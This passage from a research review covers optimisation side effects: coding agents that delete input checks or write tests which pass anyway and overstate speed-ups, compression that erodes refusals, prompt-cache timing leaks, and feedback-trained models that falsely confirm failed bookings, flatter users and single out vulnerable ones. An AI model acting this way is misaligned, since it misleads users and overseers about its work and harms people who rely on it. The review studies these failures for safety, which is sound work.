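The gate failed because a scanner looks for known patterns of bad code, and deleting a check may leave no such pattern behind. In one case, when asked to simplify a program, the model removed a function that checked users' input before it reached a database. The remaining code still sent its database queries in an approved way, so two scanners reported nothing new. In another, when asked to improve performance, the model replaced specific error handling with code that silently ignored errors. The scanner's count was meant to be a guardrail metric, but it could stay at zero even when the model removed a program's defences.

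It is less clear that the gate made matters worse. The paper does not state how many chains the comparison includes, though 96 would fit all the percentages. In that case, 12 chains got worse without the gate and 20 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Combining the scanner with tests gave the same result as no protection, which would be odd if scanning itself were harmful. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model took a clean scan as a sign of safety and attempted larger rewrites. But the model added and deleted almost as many lines in total with the gate (71,348) as without it (71,998).

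The paper's own system, SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, protects security checks directly. In each round, it first lists the parts of the program that security depends on, which the paper calls anchors. It finds some by name, such as functions that begin with "validate" or "auth". To find others, it starts from a risky operation, such as opening a file, and traces back to the user's input to identify the protective functions in between. It also applies general rules, such as requiring every operation on sensitive data to go through a permission check.

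A new version must then pass its tests, cause no new scanner warnings, stay within a limit on the number of lines changed, and keep the most important anchors. If it fails, the system sends the model the reason and lets it try again. After repeated failures, the system keeps the old version. It therefore rejects a change that deletes an input check to save time, even when the scanner reports no new warnings.

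If there were 96 chains, SCAFFOLD-CEGIS cut the number with latent degradation from 12 to 2, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The trade-off is that it rejected 39 percent of proposed versions and completed only 77 percent of the requested tasks. The improvement can't be explained solely by the system changing less code, which leaves fewer opportunities for damage. The combination of tests and scanner changed even less code, yet six times as many chains got worse with it.

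The system would not protect a security check that matches none of its names, patterns or rules. The programs were single files of at most 392 lines, and the results depend on one AI reviewer. The researchers confirmed three example cases by hand but did not check all the reviewer's counts.

### Performance changes in real projects

Maintainers of open-source projects can ask for evidence before accepting a change, and coding agents used to provide it less often than people did. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study of changes made up to August 2025, found that 45.7 percent of agents' performance proposals reported some form of validation, compared with 63.6 percent of human ones. In the larger study by Peng and colleagues, which runs to June 2026, the rates were almost equal, at 82.3 percent for agents and 80.6 percent for people.

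At first, agents relied more than people did on arguments from the code, for example that a new version goes through a list once instead of many times, and less on benchmarks, which time the program before and after a change. By the second quarter of 2026, benchmarks were the main evidence in about 60 percent of agents' validated proposals, slightly more than in people's. Peng and colleagues caution that agents may have learned to write convincing reports without measuring any better. The pilot study found one proposal that claimed a 7,400-fold speed-up but included no benchmark code.

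Neither AI agents nor people say much about the drawbacks of their optimisations, such as the extra memory a program needs when it stores results for reuse. Peng and colleagues looked at proposals that used this technique or a similar one. Of the 96 that reported a gain in speed or a related measure, 17 also reported that memory use got worse, 12 reported that it improved, and 67 gave no memory figure. The rates were nearly identical for agents and people. Agents may have picked up the habit from human-written proposals, but either way, a team that wants to know an optimisation's drawbacks will have to ask. Peng and colleagues did not count security drawbacks.

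A reported speed-up may also fail to appear when someone else runs the code. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, identified 1,262 performance fixes by six coding agents and re-ran a small number of them. They tested 23 fixes that had a reported measurement but that maintainers had rejected. The claimed gain was confirmed in six, partly confirmed in four and did not appear in 13. Six of those 13 made the program slower, including one that made a database query 80 times slower. An AI agent devised the workload for 16 of the 23 tests, so some claims may have failed because the test did not match the conditions the fix was intended for.

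The researchers measured 30 accepted fixes more thoroughly, at three workload sizes. Eighteen performed as claimed, three made the program faster by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made it slower. Because the researchers selected and tested the two groups differently, these results can't show whether maintainers are good at spotting fixes that work.

The tests that came with the accepted fixes were little help in showing whether the code had improved. In 17 of the 28 cases where the new tests could run on the old code, the old code passed them too. One agent wrote a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for a task that had taken the old code about 0.04 milliseconds, so the program could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

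Qi and colleagues generated extra tests and found that 14 of the 30 accepted fixes also changed the program's behaviour in ways that their descriptions did not mention. One fix affected a rate limiter, which stops a client from sending too many requests. Once more than 1,024 clients were active, the limiter let through a client it should have held back.

In another case, an agent rewrote a permission check. The change made the program faster, but by less than the agent had claimed. It could also deny a user access that should have been inherited from a broader role, and it made some searches match permissions that they had not matched before. This case is closer to the imagined program with the missing bounds check than any of the laboratory experiments, because someone measured the speed and found a change in a security function. The researchers did not report whether an attacker could exploit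 the change.

These 30 fixes were ones the researchers could easily build and run, so the proportions may differ for agents' work in general. The researchers did not re-run any human fixes, and people make mistakes like these too.

*ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared speed with output quality. It gave each of four combinations of agent and model 54 tasks from vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. Each task described something that was slowing the program down. In 100 of the 216 attempts, the agent's version was about as fast as a human expert's or faster. An AI judge decided that 85 of these had improved the right part of the program, and in all 85 the accuracy of the language model being run stayed within the accepted range.

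The other 15 got their speed elsewhere. In one of them, the agent matched the expert's speed, but the language model's accuracy on a test fell from 32 percent to zero. The agent had written fixed sizes into the program instead of preserving the original ones, and the output was garbage. Judged only by its timings, this would have looked like a success. The models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, are no longer the best available, but run time doesn't measure whether the output is right, however good the model is.

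### Proving that the results stay the same

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, whereas a mathematical proof can cover all of them. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* describes agents that write a faster version of a function and also prove that it gives the same results as the old one. If *f* is the old function and *f*′ the new one, the agent has to prove that

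*f*(*x*) = *f*′(*x*) for every input *x*

A program called Lean checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the agent. The old function defines what counts as correct, so nobody has to list what to protect, which removes much of the risk of omitting a goal. Suppose the old function returns an error when someone requests too much memory. A version without that check would give a different result for at least one oversized request, so no valid proof could exist. The agent can still remove a check that makes no difference to the result for any input.

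Code can still become much faster under this requirement. Agents using the model GPT-5.6 Sol found faster, proved versions of 156 of 189 short functions. Half of the 189 became no more than about 12 percent faster, but a few became far faster. One function looked for the longest rising sequence in a list by trying every combination, so each extra item doubled its running time. The agent replaced this with a table of partial answers, and the new version ran more than 4,000 times faster.

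Whole applications were harder to optimise. Few are written in Lean, so the researchers first had agents translate existing programs from languages such as C and Go. They then optimised 17 of the translations, which became about 12 percent faster on average but still took nearly seven times as long to run as the original programs. The proofs also compare the optimised version only with the translation, and across a larger set of 40 programs, the translations passed about 88 percent of the tests that the originals had passed. A company that wants to speed up an existing C program therefore can't simply switch to the optimised translation. The method suits functions that are already in Lean, or critical ones that are worth moving there.

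Even a complete proof holds only if the compiler and other supporting software work correctly. The method does not yet cover code that reads files, uses the network or runs several tasks at once. If the old function has a security flaw that affects its results, the new one will have it too.

The proof also doesn't cover how long the program takes, which can matter for security as well as speed. Suppose a function compares a user's guess with a secret code of eight letters. A cautious version always checks all eight letters before answering, while a faster version stops at the first wrong letter. Both give the same answer to every guess, so an agent could prove them equivalent and keep the faster one. But an attacker who can measure the response time can then work out the letters one at a time, because a guess with a correct first letter takes slightly longer to fail. This takes at most 8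 × 26 = 208 guesses, instead of up to 26⁸ (about 209 billion). In practice the attacker may have to repeat each guess many times, because response times also vary for other reasons.

The same gap applies to the compiler that deletes the step for erasing a password. The program's results are the same with or without that step, so a proof of equal results would allow the deletion. To keep such protections, a team has to state them separately, for example by requiring that the number of steps in a comparison never depend on the secret. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* points to existing work in Lean on reasoning about how much computation programs use. It proposes using this work to prove that programs are faster, but the same approach might also help to prove that their timing doesn't reveal secrets.

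## Making models smaller and faster: effects on safety and security

AI models are expensive to run, so developers optimise the models themselves as well as the programs that models write. A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model produces good text. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 GB. That is too much for the graphics card in most laptops. With 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up

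7 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 3.5 GB

Quantisation means storing the weights in fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so every weight has to move to one of them. In a simple version the values lie a distance *s* apart, and a weight *w* becomes

*s* × round(*w* ÷ *s*)

With *s* = 0.1, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. More careful methods set the spacing separately for each small group of weights, or transform the weights beforehand so that rounding does less damage.

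Pruning removes weights, usually those closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. Pruning 20 percent of a 7-billion-weight model leaves 1.4 billion fewer numbers to multiply, but the model runs faster only on software that can skip the removed weights.

Developers then check how much ability the model has lost, commonly by measuring its accuracy on standard tasks and its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. Neither measures whether the model still refuses to help someone write malware. If the model refuses fewer harmful requests while the team tracks only memory and accuracy, safety is an omitted goal. The case is also a proxy failure if the team took good accuracy as evidence of safety.

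### Why equal accuracy does not mean equal safety

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, use the term security drift for the change in a model's security that results from making it more efficient. If *S* is some security property, such as the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses, then

drift = | *S*(original model) − *S*(optimised model) |

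Drift is an absolute value, so a fall in refusals from 90 to 75 percent and a rise from 75 to 90 percent are both drifts of 15 points. Li and colleagues stress that optimisation can weaken, preserve or improve security.

Drift can be large even when accuracy barely changes, because compression methods preserve only what their objective measures. Safety may also be unusually easy to disturb. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) describes safety training as a set of relatively small, targeted adjustments to a model's weights. Suppose safety training moved one weight from 0.21 to 0.24. If quantisation rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.2 and the adjustment is lost. An adjustment from 0.24 to 0.26 would instead become one from 0.2 to 0.3, five times as large. Refusals depend on many weights, so these rounding errors can add up or cancel out.

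Li and colleagues call this kind of rounding error numerical distortion, one of four mechanisms they think produce drift. It matters most for requests near the line between refusing and answering, where a small error can change whether the model refuses. Few ordinary tasks lie near that line, so average accuracy hardly changes.

Pruning affects safety by distorting the model's structure. A weight that contributes little to ordinary tasks may still be important for refusing harmful requests, and a method that ranks weights by size would delete it.

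Information concentration occurs when a company trains a small add-on module and leaves the main model unchanged, which is much cheaper than retraining the whole model. What the model learned from the company's data is then in one compact file. A thief can copy that file more easily than a full model, or analyse it to find out whose records the company used for training.

If a model is too big for one device, splitting it across several can expose users' information. Intermediate results then travel between the devices, and someone who intercepts them may be able to reconstruct what the user wrote.

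To measure drift, Li and colleagues gave six models the same 100 harmful requests before and after compression. They reported how many requests changed from refusal to answer, and how many changed in either direction. Subtracting one from the other gives the number of new refusals:

| Model | Refusals lost at 4 bits | Refusals gained at 4 bits | Refusals lost with 20% pruned | Refusals gained with 20% pruned |
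|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

At 4 bits, the six models together lost 34 refusals and gained 46. With pruning, they lost 44 and gained 40. These numbers don't support the paper's conclusion that compression systematically degrades safety, but they do show that compression changes which requests a model refuses. A team therefore can't assume that a compressed model will still refuse a request that the original refused.

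Some of the changes may be only in wording, because the researchers counted any answer containing a word such as "sorry", "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal. Harmful instructions with a warning attached would therefore count as one.

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu and Semenova (2026) tested three models under 11 compression methods and found that a stable overall bias score could hide large, opposite changes for different demographic groups. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), which examines compression of a model's working memory during a conversation, avoids this problem by tracking refusals separately for each prompt.

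### When quality holds up and refusals collapse

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether a team can safely skip safety tests if a compressed model's quality holds up. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, made from six models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights. Six are baselines and 45 are compressed versions. Of the compressed versions, 34 use GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, with about 8 bits per weight down to about 2. The other 11 use AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that store weights in 4 bits.

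Each version answered one set of prompts to test quality, including summaries, questions and programming tasks, and another to test safety. Kadadekar calls a version a "hidden danger" if its quality falls by no more than 2 points, or rises, while its refusals of harmful requests fall by at least 10 points. Nine versions met this definition. A tenth version, a Mistral model at about 2 bits, missed it because its quality fell by 2.12 points.

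| Model | Format | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, about 3 bits | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
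| Qwen 2.5 7B | GGUF, about 2 bits | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near miss) | GGUF, about 2 bits | −2.12 | −11.36 |

The AWQ version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 8.27 points higher on quality than the original, well above the limit of −2, so a team that checked only quality would have approved it and might have preferred it to the original. Its refusals fell by 61.82 points, six times the drop that the rule requires. If the test set had 220 requests, which fits the percentages in the table, this version refused 136 fewer than the original.

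The rise in quality is suspicious, since rounding a model's weights should not make it much better. The quality measure, BERTScore, rates how closely an answer matches a reference text in meaning. The higher score may reflect a change in the answers' style or length.

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions became less safe without a drop in quality that would have revealed the problem. Another two, both made from a small Qwen model, lost quality as well as safety, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

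Kadadekar also compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures. For every pair, higher quality went with better safety in some models and worse safety in others. This is weaker evidence than the table, because each model had only a handful of versions and chance alone can reverse the direction of a weak relationship.

An AI model, Gemma 3 12B, judged whether each answer was a refusal. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, rechecked 11,470 of the safety answers and agreed with 89.9 percent of the verdicts. None of the ten cases in the table changed category. However, two AI models can make the same mistakes, and no person checked the answers they disagreed about.

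Looking inside the models did not help find the dangerous versions. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was equally true of versions that stayed safe. The wording of refusals was a better warning sign. Models that had lost many refusals no longer began the remaining ones with the same stock phrases. A score built from four such features flagged all ten dangerous versions and left 23 of the 45 compressed versions in a low-risk group. Kadadekar tuned the score on these versions, so it needs testing on others.

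Skipping the safety tests would have saved little computing time. Generating the safety answers for all 51 combinations took about 35 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 40 for the quality answers.

One independent researcher did the study, and the largest models tested have about 7 billion weights. It used single English prompts, so it doesn't cover long conversations or other languages. Compression can also change behaviours other than refusals. *Fidelity Is Not Safety* (2026) reports that gently compressed models passed checks of perplexity, accuracy and similarity to the original, but invented steps when carrying out a written procedure.

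### Milder formats and contrary results

None of Kadadekar's 22 versions in the milder GGUF formats, which use about 4 to 8 bits, was a hidden danger, although the study's full set of checks rejected one of the 4-bit versions. AWQ and GPTQ also use 4 bits, so the number of bits can't be the whole explanation. The way each method rounds may matter, and so may the software, since the GGUF versions ran on a different program from the others.

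Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) found in *Silent Alarm* that storing models' weights in fewer bits hardly reduced their safety. They tested six models on 313 harmful prompts at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight. At 4 bits, no model gave harmful answers more often than at 16. Qwen3-8B gave them slightly less often (5.4 percent of the time, down from 6.7) and refused more often (78.9 percent, up from 75.4). At 8 bits, two models got worse, but by less than 3 percentage points.

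The same researchers also examined which words each model's internal state favoured just before it began to answer. In three ordinary Qwen3 models at 4 bits, words associated with complying became more prominent on dangerous prompts. The researchers regard such a shift as a possible early warning, though it did not lead to more harmful answers in this experiment.

Llama 3 8B fared worse in tests by Liu and colleagues, where storing its weights in 4 bits lowered its average accuracy from 67.8 to 65.3 percent but roughly doubled the share of harmful requests it complied with, from 10.7 to 21 percent on one measure. When the researchers also used 4 bits for the values the model computes as it runs, that share rose to 25.7 percent and accuracy fell to 56 percent. A team would probably notice such a large drop in accuracy, but might well accept the 2.5-point drop from storing only the weights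 in 4 bits.

Li and colleagues had found that compressing the closely related Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits did almost no harm. The contrast means that a good result for one compressed model is weak evidence about another. It doesn't prove that either model withstands compression better, because the studies used different compression methods and tests.

A compressed model may look safer partly because it knows less, and a later repair could reverse that gain. *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression* (2026) describes adjusting compressed models to recover what they had lost. The adjustment restored useful skills, but also hazardous knowledge and stereotypical associations.

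### Putting safety into the compression objective

Standard quantisation methods try to keep a model's outputs close to those of the original. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, argue that this objective is incomplete, and they add safety to it. Their method uses two reference models: the finished model, and the pre-trained model from which developers made it by training it to be helpful and safe. It adjusts the compressed model to minimise

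distance from the finished model − α × distance from the pre-trained model

Distance here means how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to the next word. The first term keeps the compressed model close to the finished one. The second pushes it away from the pre-trained one, but only for the 500 possible next words on which the finished and pre-trained models disagree most, since the effect of safety training should show there. The researchers set α, the strength of the push, to 0.75.

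They compared their method with others that store both weights and computed values in 4 bits, using a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge:

| Model | Score before compression | Best other 4-bit method | With safety in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the method recovered about half of the loss from compression. The true gain may be smaller, because the researchers chose α using scores from the same test. Other settings scored between 58.1 and 59.0, so part of the lead at α = 0.75 could be luck, although every setting beat 57.5. A model can also give the safe answer to a multiple-choice question and still comply with a harmful request. Wee and colleagues tested both behaviours on Qwen2 7B, and their method performed best on each.

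The method raised perplexity only slightly, from 8.29 to 8.41 on Llama 3.1 8B, and compressing a 7-billion-weight model took 26 minutes instead of 22. The compressed model runs no slower. However, the method requires access to the pre-trained model, which developers do not always release, and the researchers tested no model larger than 13 billion weights.

Quantisation can even repair earlier damage. Companies often fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on their own data, and this can weaken its refusals even if the data are harmless. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) try to restore the refusals while reducing the model to 8 bits. Their method preserves the model's internal values for harmless prompts and moves those for harmful prompts further away from them, because the original model clearly separated the two.

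Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on five datasets in which 0 to 20 percent of the examples were harmful. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to 37.3 percent of test requests on average. Their repair method cut this to 7.6 percent, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 47.9 to 47.2 percent. The method takes about 40 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. It requires a set of harmful prompts and was tested only on models with up to 9 billion weights.

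A developer can also prepare a model before anyone compresses it. Liu and colleagues first gave Llama 3 8B extra standard safety training. They then nudged its weights in random directions, measured how its safety changed, and adjusted the weights so that small disturbances would do less damage. The second stage added about 13 percent to the training time.

With both weights and computed values in 4 bits, the model complied with 25.7 percent of harmful requests before the extra safety training, 14.7 percent after it, and 12.3 percent after the second stage. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training. With only the weights in 4 bits, the second stage did not change the share of harmful requests the model complied with, and the two stages together lowered accuracy from 65.3 to 62.2 percent.

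Some developers shorten the text a model has to read instead of shrinking the model. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) finds that replacing a long prompt with a compressed representation lowers refusal rates. Adding a signal associated with refusal back into that representation restored the safer behaviour and kept the efficiency gains.

### What a fast answer can reveal

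Prompt caching makes a model respond sooner without changing its weights or its answers. A model must process the whole prompt before it starts to reply, and a provider can save the intermediate results of that work. If a later prompt begins with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions, the provider reuses those results and processes only the rest. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) cites an early evaluation in which this made models 1.5 to 10 times faster on graphics processors. OpenAI and Google have charged 90 percent less for the reused part of a prompt.

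However, the response time reveals whether someone has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. A function that stops checking a secret code at the first wrong letter leaks information in the same way. If all of a provider's customers share one cache, a customer can guess how another's prompt begins and use the response time to check the guess. Prompts may contain names, business plans or medical details.

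Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for shared caches at 17 companies that sell access to models. They sent long prompts of random letters from one account, then sent prompts with the same beginning from another and compared the reply times with those for entirely new prompts. In September and October 2024 they detected caching at eight companies, seven of which shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. They used only their own prompts, so the study does not show whether anyone had exploited the leak. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) finds that how easily an attacker could exploit it depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the hardware and how busy the system is.

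At least five companies made changes after Gu and colleagues informed them. A year later, Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and found that all three now kept customers' caches separate. But users shared caches again when their requests went through OpenRouter, a service that gives its users access to many providers. OpenRouter sent everyone's requests from its own account by default, so each provider treated them as coming from a single customer.

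The extent of cache sharing varied. In tests between different OpenRouter users, Groq's cache hit rate reached 100 percent, according to figures its own system returned with its answers. OpenAI's rate was 4.8 percent. Response times showed that Fireworks also shared its cache.

The sharing stopped when users connected their own provider accounts to OpenRouter, though doing so gives up some of OpenRouter's convenience and price advantages. Fahey proposes that gateways such as OpenRouter pass on a separate identifier for each user, and that providers keep a separate cache for each identifier. Users would still get faster replies when they repeated their own prompts, but would no longer benefit from work the provider had done for others.

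## Experiments on AI systems that seek user approval

User approval is a less reliable metric than a program's running time or a model's size in bytes. A computer can measure those two exactly, so the losses in optimised code and compressed models came mainly from goals that nobody measured. A thumbs-up is meant to show that an answer is good, but people can also give one to an answer that is false or bad for them.

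Suppose a user asks a chatbot to book a flight and the booking tool fails. The user sees only the chatbot's reply. If an honest report of the error earns a thumbs-up 20 percent of the time, and a confirmation earns one 90 percent of the time whether or not it is true, training on these ratings favours the false confirmation over the honest report. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because other users can't see the tool either. Flattery can cause a similar problem. Someone who is told they were right in a quarrel may be pleased at once and find out only later, or never, how the advice harmed them.

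### When the learned score and true quality part ways

Developers add a second source of error when they train a reward model to predict people's ratings, because its predictions are imperfect too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimised more strongly for a high predicted rating. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. It picked the better answer in each of 90,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model for a small model's score and used the large model to check whether the answers had actually improved.

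At first they had. Then the large model's score began to fall while the small model's kept rising. This happened when the researchers trained the language model on the small model's score, and also when they simply generated *n* answers and kept the one that scored highest. With the second method, the results followed the curve

true quality = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is how far the selection moves the answers away from what the language model would normally write. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.) The number α is the initial benefit of optimising, and β is how fast the errors catch up. Quality peaks at *d* = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, keeping the best of about 6 answers gives a quality of 0.75, the best of about 150 gives 1, and the best of 22,000 gives 0.75 again. Gao and colleagues chose the formula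 using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

Mild random errors alone can't make true quality fall, so either the small model's errors were not of this kind, or other forms of Goodhart's law were at work. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. Penalising drift from the original model had the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the answers for the same amount of drift.

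Those experiments used GPT-3 models. Researchers have since found the same rise and fall in training methods that have no separate reward model, and have reduced it by combining several reward models, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They also worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the largest possible gain is roughly

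σ√(2 × min(*K*, log(*pM*)))

where σ is how widely the quality of answers varies, *K* is the drift from the original model (the square of *d*), *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 0.01, then 10,000 comparisons support a gain of about 3σ, and a million support about 4.3σ. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by about 41 percent. Drifting further than log(*pM*) brings no more benefit and risks making the answers worse. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, Aouad and colleagues found that a curve of this form fitted the results closely.

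Both sets of experiments depend on the judge's comparisons being correct. When users reward a false confirmation because they can't see that the booking failed, more data only makes the reward model reproduce their mistake more accurately.

### Training on thumbs-up from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of mistake directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They further trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already been through safety training, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked to these users and learned from the conversations they rated especially well or badly. The researchers built four settings in which they expected user approval and user welfare to conflict.

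| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Help with a booking, when the tool fails | No mention of the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | A good mood after the user had tried it | Leave out the drawbacks |
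| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights, developed it too.

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth. The researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 percent rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else proper advice. Many of these descriptions portrayed the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model behaved the same way without such hints.

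A developer who checked a random sample of these conversations would find that at most about 2 in 100 looked bad, so an average could easily hide the harm. Standard tests did not reveal it either. After training with 2 percent vulnerable users, the model scored no worse than before on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Its written reasoning could also mislead a reviewer, because it nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

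One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. Even when it made up three quarters of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the versions tested was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to raise doubts about the trip, for instance by asking whether the user wanted to travel in bad weather. The screening model was less likely to flag this, and the trained model still didn't tell the user about the error.

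Experiments with simulated users can't show how many real people would reward harmful answers, or whether they would change their minds once they felt the consequences. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harm, and they concede that the setting with risky first steps is unrealistic. Their experiments show what training does if such feedback exists, and the 2 percent result shows that it need only come from a small minority of users. Williams and colleagues also cite a study with real people, in which training on human judgements led models to mislead the people judging them on factual and programming questions.

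### Flattering advice and the wish to make amends

Experiments with real users can test whether people approve of answers that are bad for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common such answers were. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases on average.

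The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments (with plans published in advance) with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in such a dispute and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI model for eight rounds. Some participants got an AI that endorsed their behaviour, and the others got one that disapproved. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they felt in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

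| Experiment | Participants | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on these ratings would make the model more flattering. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic.

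Changing a reply's tone or label did not change its effect on people's judgements. Participants trusted a reply less if they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A warning that advice comes from an AI would therefore probably do little to protect users.

The effects were much smaller in the live conversations, where people discussed their own lives. Willingness to make amends fell about a third as much as in the first experiment. Some of these participants may have had little to apologise for, since no panel of readers had judged their conflicts. The researchers measured intentions, not whether anyone went on to apologise. However, 75 percent of participants who got disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault in a letter to the other person, compared with 50 percent of those who got flattering ones.

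The results also don't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism, because one AI endorsed people's behaviour and the other criticised it. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as agreement.

### Flattery compared with neutral advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral version of the AI by adding a second step that removed any praise or agreement from its replies. They tested whether one conversation with a flattering AI about a conflict made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Among 1,099 participants, it did neither. Because Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, this does not refute their results, but criticism may account for much of the difference they found.

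In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a flattering or a neutral AI, then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the flattering AI expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

The same researchers also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations about their lives, on topics chosen because uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, those with the flattering AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask the people close to them. They rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral AI. They spent as much time with other people as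 the neutral AI group did, felt as well understood by them, and were no less open to the possibility of being wrong.

This is a small effect on one of several outcomes, and the researchers had classed that outcome as exploratory beforehand. They suggest it arose because people who felt almost as well understood by the AI as by their friends found their friends less satisfying. This explanation fits the data, but confirming it would require another trial, because the researchers did not vary the feeling of being understood separately from the flattery.

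When 500 other people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging AIs, 54.6 percent chose to keep talking to the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to explain that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another AI to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

People may dislike bluntness more than they enjoy flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants who used AI for everyday tasks rated an objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for a strongly flattering one. But an ordinary version without special instructions did about as well as the flattering ones. Participants did not have longer conversations with the flattering AI, so counting messages would not have revealed the preference.

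People do not accept everything an AI advises. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few participants adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly. People may scrutinise flattering advice less closely, since it matches what they already think.

### Companion chatbots and loneliness

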